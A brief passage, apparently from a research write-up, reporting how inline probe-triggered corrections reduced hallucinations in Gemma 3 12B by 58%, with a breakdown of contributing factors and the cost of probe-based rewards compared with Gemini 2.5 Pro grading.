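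With Gemma 3 12B, the complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. The corrections themselves accounted for 13 of these percentage points, the trained model's greater accuracy for 10, and the effect of inserted corrections on the text that followed for the other 35. When the researchers kept the corrections out of the text, the reduction was only 31%. A detector that runs only after the response is finished cannot have this effect on later text, however accurate it is.

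Reaching the 58% figure required generating 32 candidate corrections for each alarm and choosing the best, though a single candidate did only slightly worse. Computing rewards with the probes cost about one-ninetieth as much as having Gemini 2.5 Pro grade each correction, but the researchers first needed Gemini's labels, based partly on web searches, to train the probes.
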